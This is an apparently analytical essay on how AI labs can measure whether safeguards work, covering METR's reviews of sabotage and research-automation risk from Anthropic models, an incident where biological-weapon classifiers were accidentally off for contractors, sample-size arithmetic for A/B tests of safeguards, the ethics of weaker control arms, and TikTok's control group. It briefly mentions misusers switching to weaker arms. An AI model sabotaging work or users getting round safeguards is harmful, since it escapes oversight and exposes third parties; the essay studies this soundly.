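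In October 2025, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model was not very capable. The following May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed, but only because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the work. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, which included a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

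These reviews point to what might be called the attribution problem. When harm is rare, a safeguard that works and a safeguard that nobody needs produce the same record. Suppose a lab has a safeguard in place and expects 0.002 disasters a year, or one in 500 years. There are at least two ways to get that figure:

| | Disasters per year without the safeguard | Share the safeguard prevents | Disasters per year with it |
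|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard works | 0.02 | 90% | 0.002 |
| The safeguard is useless | 0.002 | 0% | 0.002 |

As with the salmon, more years under the same policy can't show which explanation is true, and turning the safeguard off for a year would barely help. That year would have a 98% chance of passing without a disaster under the first explanation and 99.8% under the second.

METR avoided this problem by using a different kind of evidence. If tests show that a model can't carry out the dangerous task, the risk would be low with or without the safeguard, and the lab can learn this without waiting for disasters. But this evidence holds only until a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic warns that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The lab would then depend on its safeguards, having learned almost nothing about their effect in the earlier years, when the risk was low.

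From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons were accidentally off for all traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly, and Anthropic thinks a dangerous person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

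The company later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message the contractors had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

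This could mean that the classifiers are unnecessary, but there are other explanations. Contractors work under their own names for an employer, most of their conversations were short, and the search may have missed something. Even if the search was perfect and contractors are just like the public, finding no attacker among 50,000 people is compatible with a rate of one in 17,000, or about 6,000 attackers among 100 million users. If Anthropic had chosen the group randomly and had working logs, it could at least have compared similar groups of users.

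The gap also undermines a basic assumption in a safety case, that the safeguards are running. Clymer and colleagues justify this assumption by citing the developer's commitments and judging that outsiders are unlikely to remove the safeguards. When Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, the classifiers were still off for contractors, and the company had not considered the platforms a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

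## Which safeguard effects can a live experiment measure?

Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for about 50,000 contractors. Even if the company had chosen those people at random and compared them with 50,000 users whose classifiers were on, it would have learned almost nothing about how much misuse the classifiers prevent. A comparison of that size can reliably detect a 20% fall in a type of misuse only if at least one user in 140 engages in it, and attempts to build biological weapons are far rarer than that.

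### How many users a test needs

Suppose a lab randomly assigns its users to two arms of equal size. In the arm with the weaker safeguard, one user in a thousand is harmed during the test. The stronger safeguard would prevent 20% of these harms, but the lab doesn't know this. It can only count the harms in each arm and check whether the difference is too large to be chance.

With 353,000 users in each arm, the weaker arm will average about 353 harmful events and the stronger arm about 282, a gap of 71, but the actual gap will vary by chance. When events are rare and independent, the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of roughly the square root of their sum, here √635, or about 25. If the two safeguards were equally good, the gap would exceed 49 in either direction only about 5% of the time, so researchers conventionally treat a gap that large as evidence of a real effect.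 Because the gap here averages 71, it will exceed 49 in about 80% of such tests. This 80% is the test's statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists.

If p is the rate of harm under the weaker safeguard and r is the share that the stronger one prevents, the general rule is

users per arm ≈ 7.85 · (2 − r) / (r² · p)

The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the 5% and 80% standards. For a 20% fall, the rule gives 353/p. The required number of users is inversely proportional to the square of the effect (*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement*, 2024), so a lab that wants to detect a 10% fall needs about four times as many.

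| Rate of harm under the weaker safeguard | Users per arm | Events in the weaker arm | Events in the stronger arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 353,000 | 353 | 282 | 71 |
| 1 in a million | 353 million | 353 | 282 | 71 |
| 1 in a billion | 353 billion | 353 | 282 | 71 |

The experiment in the second row would need most of the users of the largest chatbots, and the one in the third row would need more than 80 times the world's population.

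### The same 71 harms

The number of users in the table rises a millionfold, but the number of harmful events stays the same. The weaker arm always has about 71 more than it would have had under the stronger safeguard. Multiplying the number of users by the difference in rates, r · p, shows why:

extra harmful events ≈ 7.85 · (2 − r) / r

The base rate, p, has cancelled out. A lab learns very little from users who come to no harm, so it has to keep adding users until enough of them have been harmed. Advertisers plan tests in a similar way, although they count events they want, such as purchases, rather than harms. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (2018) expresses the requirement for 80% power as a minimum number of these events, called conversions, in the control group.

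Larger effects cost fewer harms:

| Share of harm the stronger safeguard prevents | Users per arm if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Extra events in the weaker arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 149 |
| 20% | 353,000 | 71 |
| 50% | 47,000 | 24 |
| 90% | 10,700 | about 10 |

The approximation is rough in the last row, where the stronger arm would average only one event, but an exact calculation for a perfect safeguard gives a similar answer. If the stronger arm has no events, the weaker arm needs at least six to show a difference, because five events would all land in the same arm by luck about 6% of the time. To have an 80% chance of seeing six, the weaker arm must average about eight, so confirming even a safeguard that never fails would take about eight harmful events.

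This rules out live comparison for catastrophes. No lab could let eight biological attacks happen to confirm that a classifier stops all such attacks, and it would have to end the experiment after the first. Live comparison is practical for frequent, minor harms. If a strict filter wrongly blocks one user in a hundred each week, a lab can detect a 20% improvement with about 35,000 users per arm, and 71 people would miss an answer that the better filter would have given them.

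An experiment that involves both kinds of harm will measure only one of them. A lab that loosens its biology classifier for a random group can measure quite precisely how many more students get answers, but the data will contain nothing useful about catastrophic misuse. If staff treat the missing figure as zero, almost every such experiment will seem to favour the looser setting.

Whether the lab causes the 71 harms depends on which safeguard users already have. If everyone has the weaker one, the experiment adds no harm, and the arm that gets the stronger one has 71 fewer events than it would have had. If everyone has the stronger one, the lab causes the extra harms by weakening it for one arm. Putting only one user in ten in that arm reduces the extra harms to about 43, but the test then needs three times as many users in total. For a 20% effect, the extra harms can't fall below about 39,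 however large the other arm is.

### Conversations about suicide

Few labs publish rates to put into these formulas. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI warned that the estimate could change materially as it improved its methods.

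These conversations are not themselves failures, since someone in distress may get help from one. A safeguard is supposed to reduce the number of bad responses and, through them, the number of people who come to harm. OpenAI did not give a live rate for either. Suppose that 5% of these users receive a bad response in a given week, and that one in a thousand of those comes to serious harm because of it. A one-week test would then need these numbers to detect a 20% fall:

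| Event | Weekly rate | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with explicit signs of suicidal intent | 1 in 670 (OpenAI's estimate) | 235,000 |
| Bad response in such a conversation | 1 in 13,300 (assumed) | 4.7 million |
| Serious harm from a bad response | 1 in 13.3 million (assumed) | 4.7 billion |

OpenAI could have run the second comparison on just over 1% of its users. A large improvement would be even easier to detect. The company estimated that its update had reduced responses that fell short of its policies by 65% in real use. Detecting a reduction of that size would require about 330,000 users per arm and lead to 16 extra bad responses.

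The third comparison is impossible in a week but might be possible in a year, because each user would contribute 52 weeks of data. If the weeks were independent, about 90 million users per arm would be enough. But someone in crisis this week is more likely to be in crisis next week, so the lab would need more. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) developed methods for correlated data of this kind in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*. ChatGPT might still have enough users, but the test would require about 71 more people to come to serious harm in the weaker arm.

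OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports early measurements, from A/B tests, of bad responses among users who tried the new models. Bad responses were extremely rare and the tests were relatively small, so the estimates had wide error bars. The results for self-harm and suicide were neutral for one model and better for the other, both with low statistical confidence. For emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor with high confidence, although it had scored slightly worse on OpenAI's tests before release. OpenAI explained that the pre-release tests use difficult conversations close to a worst case, while the live measurements cover actual use.

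OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reported no observed increase in bad responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during online experiments. How reassuring this is depends on how large the experiments were. With a million users per arm and one bad response for every 13,300 users, each arm would average 75 bad responses. If the new model raised the rate by 30%, the test would miss the increase about 60% of the time.

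Newer figures on the prevalence of suicide-related conversations are hard to find. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports improvements on difficult internal tests, such as a 39% gain in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases that develop over several conversations, but gives no new prevalence estimate. Test scores cannot replace one, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its hard examples are not representative of average use.

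More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns would be flagged as potentially breaking the company's harassment policy if no other safeguard intervened. A live test would need about 630,000 turns per arm to detect a 20% fall in that rate, or more if the turns came from the same few conversations.

OpenAI got this figure without showing anyone a harassing message. It took conversations that users had already had with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and labelled the results automatically. A lab could compare two versions of a model's refusal training in the same way, without giving anyone the worse answers. OpenAI says the method has significant biases, partly because it can't fully reconstruct the original context. It also can't show what the user would have done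 next. A lab should usually try this kind of replay first for questions about the content of responses, but it needs a live experiment to learn how people react to those responses.

### From a bad response to a harmed person

Labs mostly measure model responses because they can see them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its longer test scenarios about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour improved, but weaker evidence about whether people were harmed, since some will come to harm after a good answer and most will not after a bad one.

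The harm itself usually happens where the lab can't see it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her parents, her therapist or her best friend. After her death, a company looking only at account activity would have seen a user who stopped logging in, as many do when they lose interest. Misuse is also hard to observe, because someone can copy a dangerous answer today and use it months later.

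Any measure taken inside the product is therefore a proxy, something the lab counts in place of the outcome it cares about. Proxies can mislead even when users are assigned at random. Suppose a new safeguard responds to every mention of suicide with a list of helplines, and users who dislike this stop mentioning it or move to another chatbot. The lab would record fewer conversations about suicide and fewer bad responses, whether or not anyone was safer. It could survey some users later or ask their permission to link their records to health data, but the people in most danger may be the least likely to agree.

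Some harms, such as emotional reliance, can build up over months, so a two-week test may end before its arms differ. OpenAI also found that some risks are visible only across conversations, when an innocent-looking request follows a sign of distress in an earlier one. A lab that grades one message at a time would count that request as harmless in both arms.

Errors in counting bad responses lead to more of them during the experiment, because the lab needs more users to detect the same effect. OpenAI uses automated systems to find rare conversations and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real ones. Suppose half the flagged responses in the weaker arm are false alarms, and false alarms are equally common in both arms. A real fall of 20% then looks like a fall of 10%. The lab needs about twice as many users, and the weaker arm has 149 extra bad responses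 instead of 71. If nine in ten flags are false, it has about 780. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms but not all, because the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

### When one arm affects the other

All these calculations assume that a user's result depends only on that user's own safeguard. Interference, like that between neighbouring farms in the badger trial, breaks this assumption. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives a retail example, where a change to some products can take sales from the rest.

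A mild form of mixing occurs when one person has several accounts or uses a chatbot without logging in. If a tenth of the activity in each arm takes place under the other arm's safeguard, a 20% difference shrinks to about 16%, and the lab needs 56% more users to detect it. Tests of safeguards for teenagers are especially vulnerable to mixing. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the company detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. A test of stricter rules for under-18s could leave many teenagers under the adult rules in both arms.

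People who want to misuse a model may deliberately switch to the arm with the weaker safeguard. Suppose each arm would normally attract 100 attempts at misuse, of which 50 succeed under the weaker safeguard and 40 under the stronger. If 30 attempts move from the stronger arm to the weaker one, the weaker arm will have 65 successes and the stronger arm 28. The stronger safeguard will then appear to prevent 57% of successful misuse, when the true figure is 20%. Total successes will also rise from 90 to 93.

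Interference can also hide a real effect. If the lab discovers a new form of abuse in the weaker arm and blocks it for everyone, the difference between the arms shrinks. The lab should still block the abuse, but it has to analyze the results from before and after the change separately.

A lab can check for movement by comparing the number of attempts in each arm, which random assignment should make about equal at the start. An imbalance suggests movement but doesn't prove it, because people who meet a stricter safeguard may simply try more often.

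### Users, organisations, regions or weeks

Assigning safeguards by user gives a lab many units and therefore high statistical power. This works well for effects that stay with one person, such as whether a student gives up after a blocked request. Assigning them by conversation would provide even more units, but what happens in one conversation can affect the next. ChatGPT now keeps short safety notes about serious warning signs and can use them in later conversations, so a note made under one safeguard could change an answer given under another.

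Colleagues share accounts, tools and answers, so assigning whole organisations often makes sense. But members of the same organisation resemble one another, so 200 of them provide less information than 200 strangers. The usual correction multiplies the required number of users by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of users in each organisation and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 200 users in each organisation and a ρ of only 0.01, the lab needs three times as many users, and the extra harms triple from 71 to about 210. Someone acting alone belongs to no organisation, so the lab may learn little about the people it is most worried about.

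Randomizing by region keeps more of the sharing inside one arm, but there are few regions, and they differ in language, law and other ways. Suppose the change in harm during the test varies between regions with a standard deviation of 20%, for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. With five regions in each arm, a lab could reliably detect only effects of 35% or more, however many users each region had. Detecting a 20% effect would take at least 16 regions per arm.

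The last option is to give everyone the same safeguard and change it over time. In a switchback experiment, researchers switch a whole unit, such as a city, between treatments in a random order. A lab could do this with all its users by randomly choosing a safeguard setting for each week. Nobody could move to a weaker arm, because everyone would have the same setting at any moment, although some people might notice the changes and wait for a weaker setting.

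Switching between weeks of strong and weak safeguards works well for measuring effects that appear and fade quickly, such as how often people rephrase a blocked request. It works poorly for measuring misuse, because someone can use an answer from a weak week during a strong one, and an account banned in a strong week stays banned in the weak week that follows. Longer blocks of time reduce this carry-over but leave fewer blocks to compare. Randomizing their order also protects the comparison against a single news story or model release. But if a safeguard becomes less effective over time, as Canada's hatcheries may have, the average over all the weeks will hide the decline.

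No choice of unit removes every problem, and each step up from the individual user requires a larger experiment. The individual user is probably the right unit for testing a safeguard against ordinary rudeness, because misusers have little reason to move. When determined people want to get around a safeguard, there may be too few of the units that best contain interference to measure the safeguard's effect at all.

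### Stopping early

A lab has to choose the size of a test before it knows the size of the effect, and a wrong guess can lead to avoidable harm. Suppose it plans for a 20% reduction in harm, but the stronger safeguard prevents 90%. If the lab waits for the planned 353 harmful events in the arm with the weaker safeguard, the stronger safeguard would have prevented about 318 of them. Roughly ten events in that arm would have been enough to detect an effect that large.

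The ordinary significance test is no longer valid if a lab looks at the results every day and stops as soon as the difference is significant, because each look is another opportunity for a large gap to appear by chance. If a lab checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first result that passes the 5% standard, it will find a difference between two identical safeguards about 19% of the time. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) calls conclusions reached this way "wholly unreliable".

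They proposed a test that stays valid whenever the user decides to stop. Its stricter standard keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, however often anyone checks the results. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared this kind of test with ordinary ones in simulated surveys where nothing had any effect, checking after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. The ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the anytime-valid version stayed under 5%. Companies already use such methods at scale. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, describe a service that Adobe released to its customers and checked on thousands of real experiments.

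If the effect is exactly as large as the lab expected, the stricter standard means that an anytime-valid test will usually need more users than a single analysis at the end, and so more harmful events will occur. The test shortens the experiment most when the weaker safeguard turns out to be much worse than anyone thought, which is also when stopping early matters most.

A lab can't respond to harm it hasn't yet recorded. If a bad response takes a month to lead to harm and the lab assigns all its users in the first week, the weaker arm will look safe until the whole group has been exposed. The lab can add users gradually and wait between groups, but the wait has to be at least as long as the delay, and for misuse the delay may be unknown.

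## Is it acceptable to give some people a weaker safeguard?

Even if a lab stops its test as soon as the evidence allows, some people will have had the weaker safeguard until then. Medical researchers face the same problem whenever they give half their patients a treatment that may turn out to be worse. They usually justify this by equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better.

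### When experts disagree

The strictest form of equipoise allows a doctor to offer a patient a place in a trial only while the doctor is personally unsure which treatment is better. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) traces this version to Charles Fried. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, objected that hardly any trial could begin or finish under this rule, because the investigator could never have a preference during the trial. He proposed to require honest disagreement within the expert community instead, so that a doctor may have a firm opinion as long as informed colleagues hold the opposite one.

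Freedman's version still rules out some trials. *Duty and healing*, an account of his work, explains that researchers may not give patients a placebo when a proven treatment exists, because experts already know the treatment is better.

Some safeguard experiments would pass this test. Suppose a lab's model can respond to a mention of suicide either by listing helplines immediately or by having a longer conversation first. If clinicians disagree about which is better, users in both arms get a response that some competent clinicians would recommend. The lab should look for this disagreement among outside experts as well as its own staff, because its staff may benefit if the model refuses less often.

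An experiment that switches the response off for a random group would probably fail the test. Clinicians might not know whether the response prevents 10% of harm or 50%, but if everyone agrees that it helps, uncertainty about how much is not equipoise. This is a problem for labs, which often want to know the size of the benefit most of all. Uncertainty about size can matter to equipoise if the safeguard also does harm. For example, a filter that blocks many students may be worth having if it prevents half of all misuse but not if it prevents a tenth, so experts who disagree about the size may also disagree about whether to have the filter.

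### Users and everybody else

In most medical trials, the patient who receives the treatment also bears its risks. In a safeguard experiment, the risks can fall on someone else. If a lab loosens its biology classifier for some accounts, a student in that arm gets more answers, while most of the added risk falls on people whom an attacker in the same arm might harm. For those people, the looser setting can only be worse. Experts may disagree about whether it is better overall, but they are then weighing one person's interests against another's, which Freedman's rule was not designed for.

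Users can at least consent to risks to themselves, and a large platform can ask them to. For its studies of the 2020 US election, Meta invited people through notices at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, participants were adults who gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time. In one study, researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, a feed that showed the newest posts first.

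Platforms run most of their tests without asking users for consent. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that users rarely know about A/B tests, and that the risk is usually minimal because the tests compare things like the wording of a message. For sensitive topics, it suggests that researchers obtain consent or, if advance notice would spoil the experiment, tell participants afterwards. However, telling participants afterwards is a poor substitute for consent when the test could have put them in danger.

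Requiring consent also limits what a lab can learn, because volunteers differ from other people and may behave differently if they know a filter is weaker. Consent doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker would agree to a weaker safeguard and nobody can ask the future victims. This is also true of smaller harms, such as when a user agrees to a model that refuses less and uses it to write a harassing message to a colleague who never agreed to the experiment.

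A lab therefore has to keep third parties at least as safe as they were under the baseline, or get approval from someone entitled to decide on the public's behalf. The Australian Parliament gave this kind of approval when it agreed to open protected reefs to fishing.

Random assignment doesn't spread the danger evenly among users either. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes a study of 231 million adult Facebook accounts in the US. Sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting false claims supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of the material from those sources. If a random tenth of users lacked a safeguard against such material, most of them would see little difference, and a minority would bear nearly all the harm. A lab that looked only at the average harm per user could conclude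 that the experiment was harmless.

### Facebook's experiments

The best-known dispute over a platform experiment was about Facebook's news feed rather than a safeguard. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 users, hiding some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. In 2014 Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that people who saw fewer positive posts went on to use about one fewer positive word per thousand. Critics objected that Facebook had tried to alter people's moods without their knowledge, relying on a general data policy as consent. The journal later published a statement of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out.

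Facebook's integrity holdouts are closer to a safeguard experiment. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* (2026) says the company leaves a small share of rule-breaking content in place for up to 28 days to compare it with content it has acted on. An undated copy gives the limit as seven days. The company never delays action on severe violations, such as images of child exploitation.

This policy holds out posts rather than people, so it exposes anyone who sees a held-out post and anyone the post attacks, and neither group can opt out. Meta says the holdouts show how much its enforcement reduces harmful content and where to invest, but its statement includes no results, so outsiders can't judge whether the knowledge was worth the exposure.

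Facebook also planned an experiment that would have added protection for some users without reducing it for anyone in the test. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked internal plan, proposed testing three limits on how posts spread through resharing, to see which best reduced inflammatory content in countries at risk of violence. The limits would have applied to 3% of users for a month, with another 1% as controls. But the company had designed these measures for crises, and someone who believed they worked could fairly ask why it would give them to so few people if violence broke out that month.

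### TikTok's control group

The closest precedent for a deliberately weaker safeguard comes from TikTok. In 2021 the company changed its recommendation algorithm to show users fewer long runs of potentially harmful videos, such as those about sadness or extreme dieting. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that TikTok left the change off for 10% of its US users, about 15 million people. An internal document described this as a balance between safety and the ability to measure the change's effect on daily use of the app.

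In January 2022, TikTok randomly assigned Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, to this control group. He died by suicide within a month. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* reports that TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. TikTok found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but broke no rules, and that almost 10% broke the rules.

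His death does not show that the safeguard would have saved him. At the general US rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a group of 15 million would have around 2,000 a year regardless of what its members watched. Only a comparison between the two arms could show whether the safeguard prevented any suicides. But TikTok had put a minor in the arm without a protection it had built for this kind of danger, mainly to learn about engagement.

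The experiment is very hard to defend by Freedman's standard. TikTok believed in the safeguard enough to give it to 90% of its users. It was unsure whether the safer feed would make the app less absorbing, a question about the company's interests rather than about which feed was better for a 16-year-old.

TikTok's experiment was also far larger than it needed to be. The company's own review, written in March 2023, recommended a control group of under 1% and a test of seven days instead of up to a year. Even a 1% control group would have left at least 1.8 million people without the update, according to the review. If 15 million people stayed in the control group for a full year, they spent more than 400 times as many days without the safeguard as 1.8 million people would in a week. A week is too short to detect harm that builds up slowly, but TikTok was not mainly trying to measure that. A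 former leader of its trust and safety team said the company should also have excluded minors, and content such as suicide videos, from the experiment.

TikTok allegedly went further in 2023 with Algo Refresh, a tool that lets people reset their recommendations. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) describes a claim that thousands of users who turned the tool on got a version that did nothing. A product manager had objected that the feature was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". Patients in a placebo trial know they may get the placebo, but these users had asked for protection and, if the allegation is true, TikTok let them believe they had it.

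### Do people object to experiments or to bad policies?

Some of the anger at such tests may be a reaction to experiments in general. Meyer (2015), a scholar of research ethics, describes an "A/B illusion" in which people see risk and an imbalance of power in an experiment but not in an untested policy that somebody powerful imposes on everyone.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about a leader who introduced policy A, introduced policy B, or ran a randomised test of A against B, then rated how appropriate the decision was. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections and could use posters or badges. People often approved of either policy for everyone but disapproved of the test. This pattern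 held even when chance determined which treatment patients received in all three versions. Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) suggests one explanation, based on participants' comments: an experiment forces people to accept that even experts don't know what to do.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion. Across the six studies in their paper *Critical Condition*, people accepted a company's experiment whenever they accepted every policy it tested, even if the experiment involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. If they found one of the policies unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment, though less strongly than the policy.

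They also thought that Meyer's group had used the wrong comparison. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, gave the example of a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30% of people, but assigning the desserts at random is objectionable to 60%, even though nobody in the example dislikes experiments. They argued that the experiment should be compared with whichever policy each person likes least. When they estimated this for seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments averaged 3.48 out of 5 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

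Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate all three options, which made the comparison direct:

| Scenario | Average rating of each person's less-liked policy | Average rating of the experiment | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
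| Drug choice at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Employee retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, participants rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. About a quarter objected to the experiment without objecting to either policy. But opinions were divided, and most participants ranked the drug experiment best.

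This didn't end the dispute. Dietvorst and his co-authors had already warned that the experimental versions of some scenarios added more than randomisation. For example, only in the experimental version is the doctor who compares two drugs unsure how to treat his patients, and he may be breaking the law by running a trial without oversight. Nina Mazar and colleagues later replicated one of the original studies but concluded from six modified versions that the effect was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that Mazar's team had changed too much for the new versions to support that conclusion.

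Some people probably dislike experiments themselves, at least in some settings, so a lab that randomly assigns users one of two reasonable filters might face unfair criticism. But this research is little help to a company in TikTok's position, because the critics objected to one of the arms. They would presumably also have objected if TikTok had built the safeguard and given it to nobody.

### Is one policy for everyone also an experiment?

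Meyer's argument has a sharper form, which is that a lab with one untested safeguard is already experimenting on all its users and merely failing to collect the results. Suppose a lab must choose between a strict and a loose setting. If everyone has the wrong one, there are 100 more harms a month than under the right one. A one-month test with half the users in each arm will reliably show which is right, at a cost of 50 extra harms. The lab could instead give everyone the strict setting for a year without testing it:

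| Chance that the strict setting is right | Expected extra harms in a year, strict for everyone | Expected extra harms in a year, test first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 50 |
| 90% | 120 | 50 |
| 99% | 12 | 50 |

The argument is correct when the lab thinks each setting is equally likely to be better. The test then exposes nobody to a setting that the lab thinks is worse, and it prevents many later harms. The test still reduces the expected total number of harms when the lab is 90% sure that the strict setting is better, and stops doing so only when the lab is about 96% sure.

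At 90%, though, there is no longer equipoise, because a user in the loose arm has a 90% chance of having the wrong setting, compared with 10% in the strict arm. The lab would knowingly be giving some people the setting that is probably worse, for everyone's later benefit. It could reply that each user had the same chance of being put in either arm, and that each can expect less harm over the year than without a test. That is a reasonable defence of a month-long test if the people in it stay long enough to benefit, but a bad defence of leaving the same people in the loose arm for a year.

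Third parties don't belong to either arm, but if the same public is exposed all year, it too can expect fewer harms with the test. However, the table assumes many separate harms that the lab can observe within the month, so the argument doesn't extend to catastrophes or to misuse that the lab never sees.

The argument also applies only to untested safeguards. It can justify comparing two new classifiers, but not removing a classifier that already has good evidence behind it.

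### Conditions for a responsible experiment

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, starts from a similar idea. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he argues that people can't fully know the effects of some technologies before society uses them, so introducing one is in effect a social experiment. He then asks when such an experiment is acceptable, and adapts four principles of medical ethics into 16 conditions:

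| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to get the knowledge; the organisers monitor risks while respecting privacy; they can and will adapt or stop; they contain the risks as far as is reasonable; they scale up deliberately; they stay flexible and avoid lock-in; they do not undermine resilience |
| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits; it is clear who is responsible for each part of the experiment |
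| Respecting autonomy | Subjects know about the experiment; a democratically legitimate body approves it; subjects can influence it; subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out, or get extra protection or a particular benefit; hazards and benefits are fairly distributed; harm is reversible or, failing that, the organisers compensate people for it |

TikTok's test did badly on several of these. Its users did not know about the control group and so could not opt out of it, minors got no extra protection, and, according to the review, the test was much larger and longer than necessary.

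A careful lab could meet most of the conditions when it compares two versions of a response to its own users. The first condition would often require it to try replaying old conversations before running a live test. The conditions are harder to meet in experiments on misuse, because some of them conflict. Announcing which accounts have the weaker filter would inform the subjects but also help attackers find those accounts. The lab could announce the experiment without revealing who is in which arm, but bystanders would still have no way to withdraw. Approval by a legitimate public body therefore matters more, since it is the only condition that gives bystanders any say.

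### European rules on live testing

The European Union's AI Act makes several similar conditions legally binding, but for a narrow group of systems. Article 60 covers tests in real-world conditions of systems on the Act's main high-risk list, Annex III, which includes AI used to sort job applicants, grade students, assess creditworthiness or help the police. The company must:

- submit a testing plan to the national authority and get its approval, which in some countries the company can assume if it hears nothing for 30 days;
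- register the test and limit it to six months, with a possible extension of six more;
- protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability;
- have qualified staff oversee the test;
- make sure that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions;
- report serious incidents, and fix the problem or else suspend or end the test.

Article 61 requires participants' informed consent before the test, with a dated record. They must be told the test's purpose, length and possible inconveniences, and how to refuse, withdraw or have a decision reversed. Consent isn't required for some police tests where asking for it would defeat the purpose. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. The company remains liable for any damage the test causes.

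Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these two articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for Annex III systems to as late as 2 December 2027.

A lab that varies the safeguards on a general chatbot would usually fall outside Articles 60 and 61. A chatbot isn't on the high-risk list unless the company intends it for one of the listed uses, and the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial before a product is on the market. The lab therefore wouldn't need consent under Article 61, but it also couldn't use Article 60 as permission. Since August 2025, the Act has also required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, with no exception for users in an experiment.

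### What a lab would have to answer for

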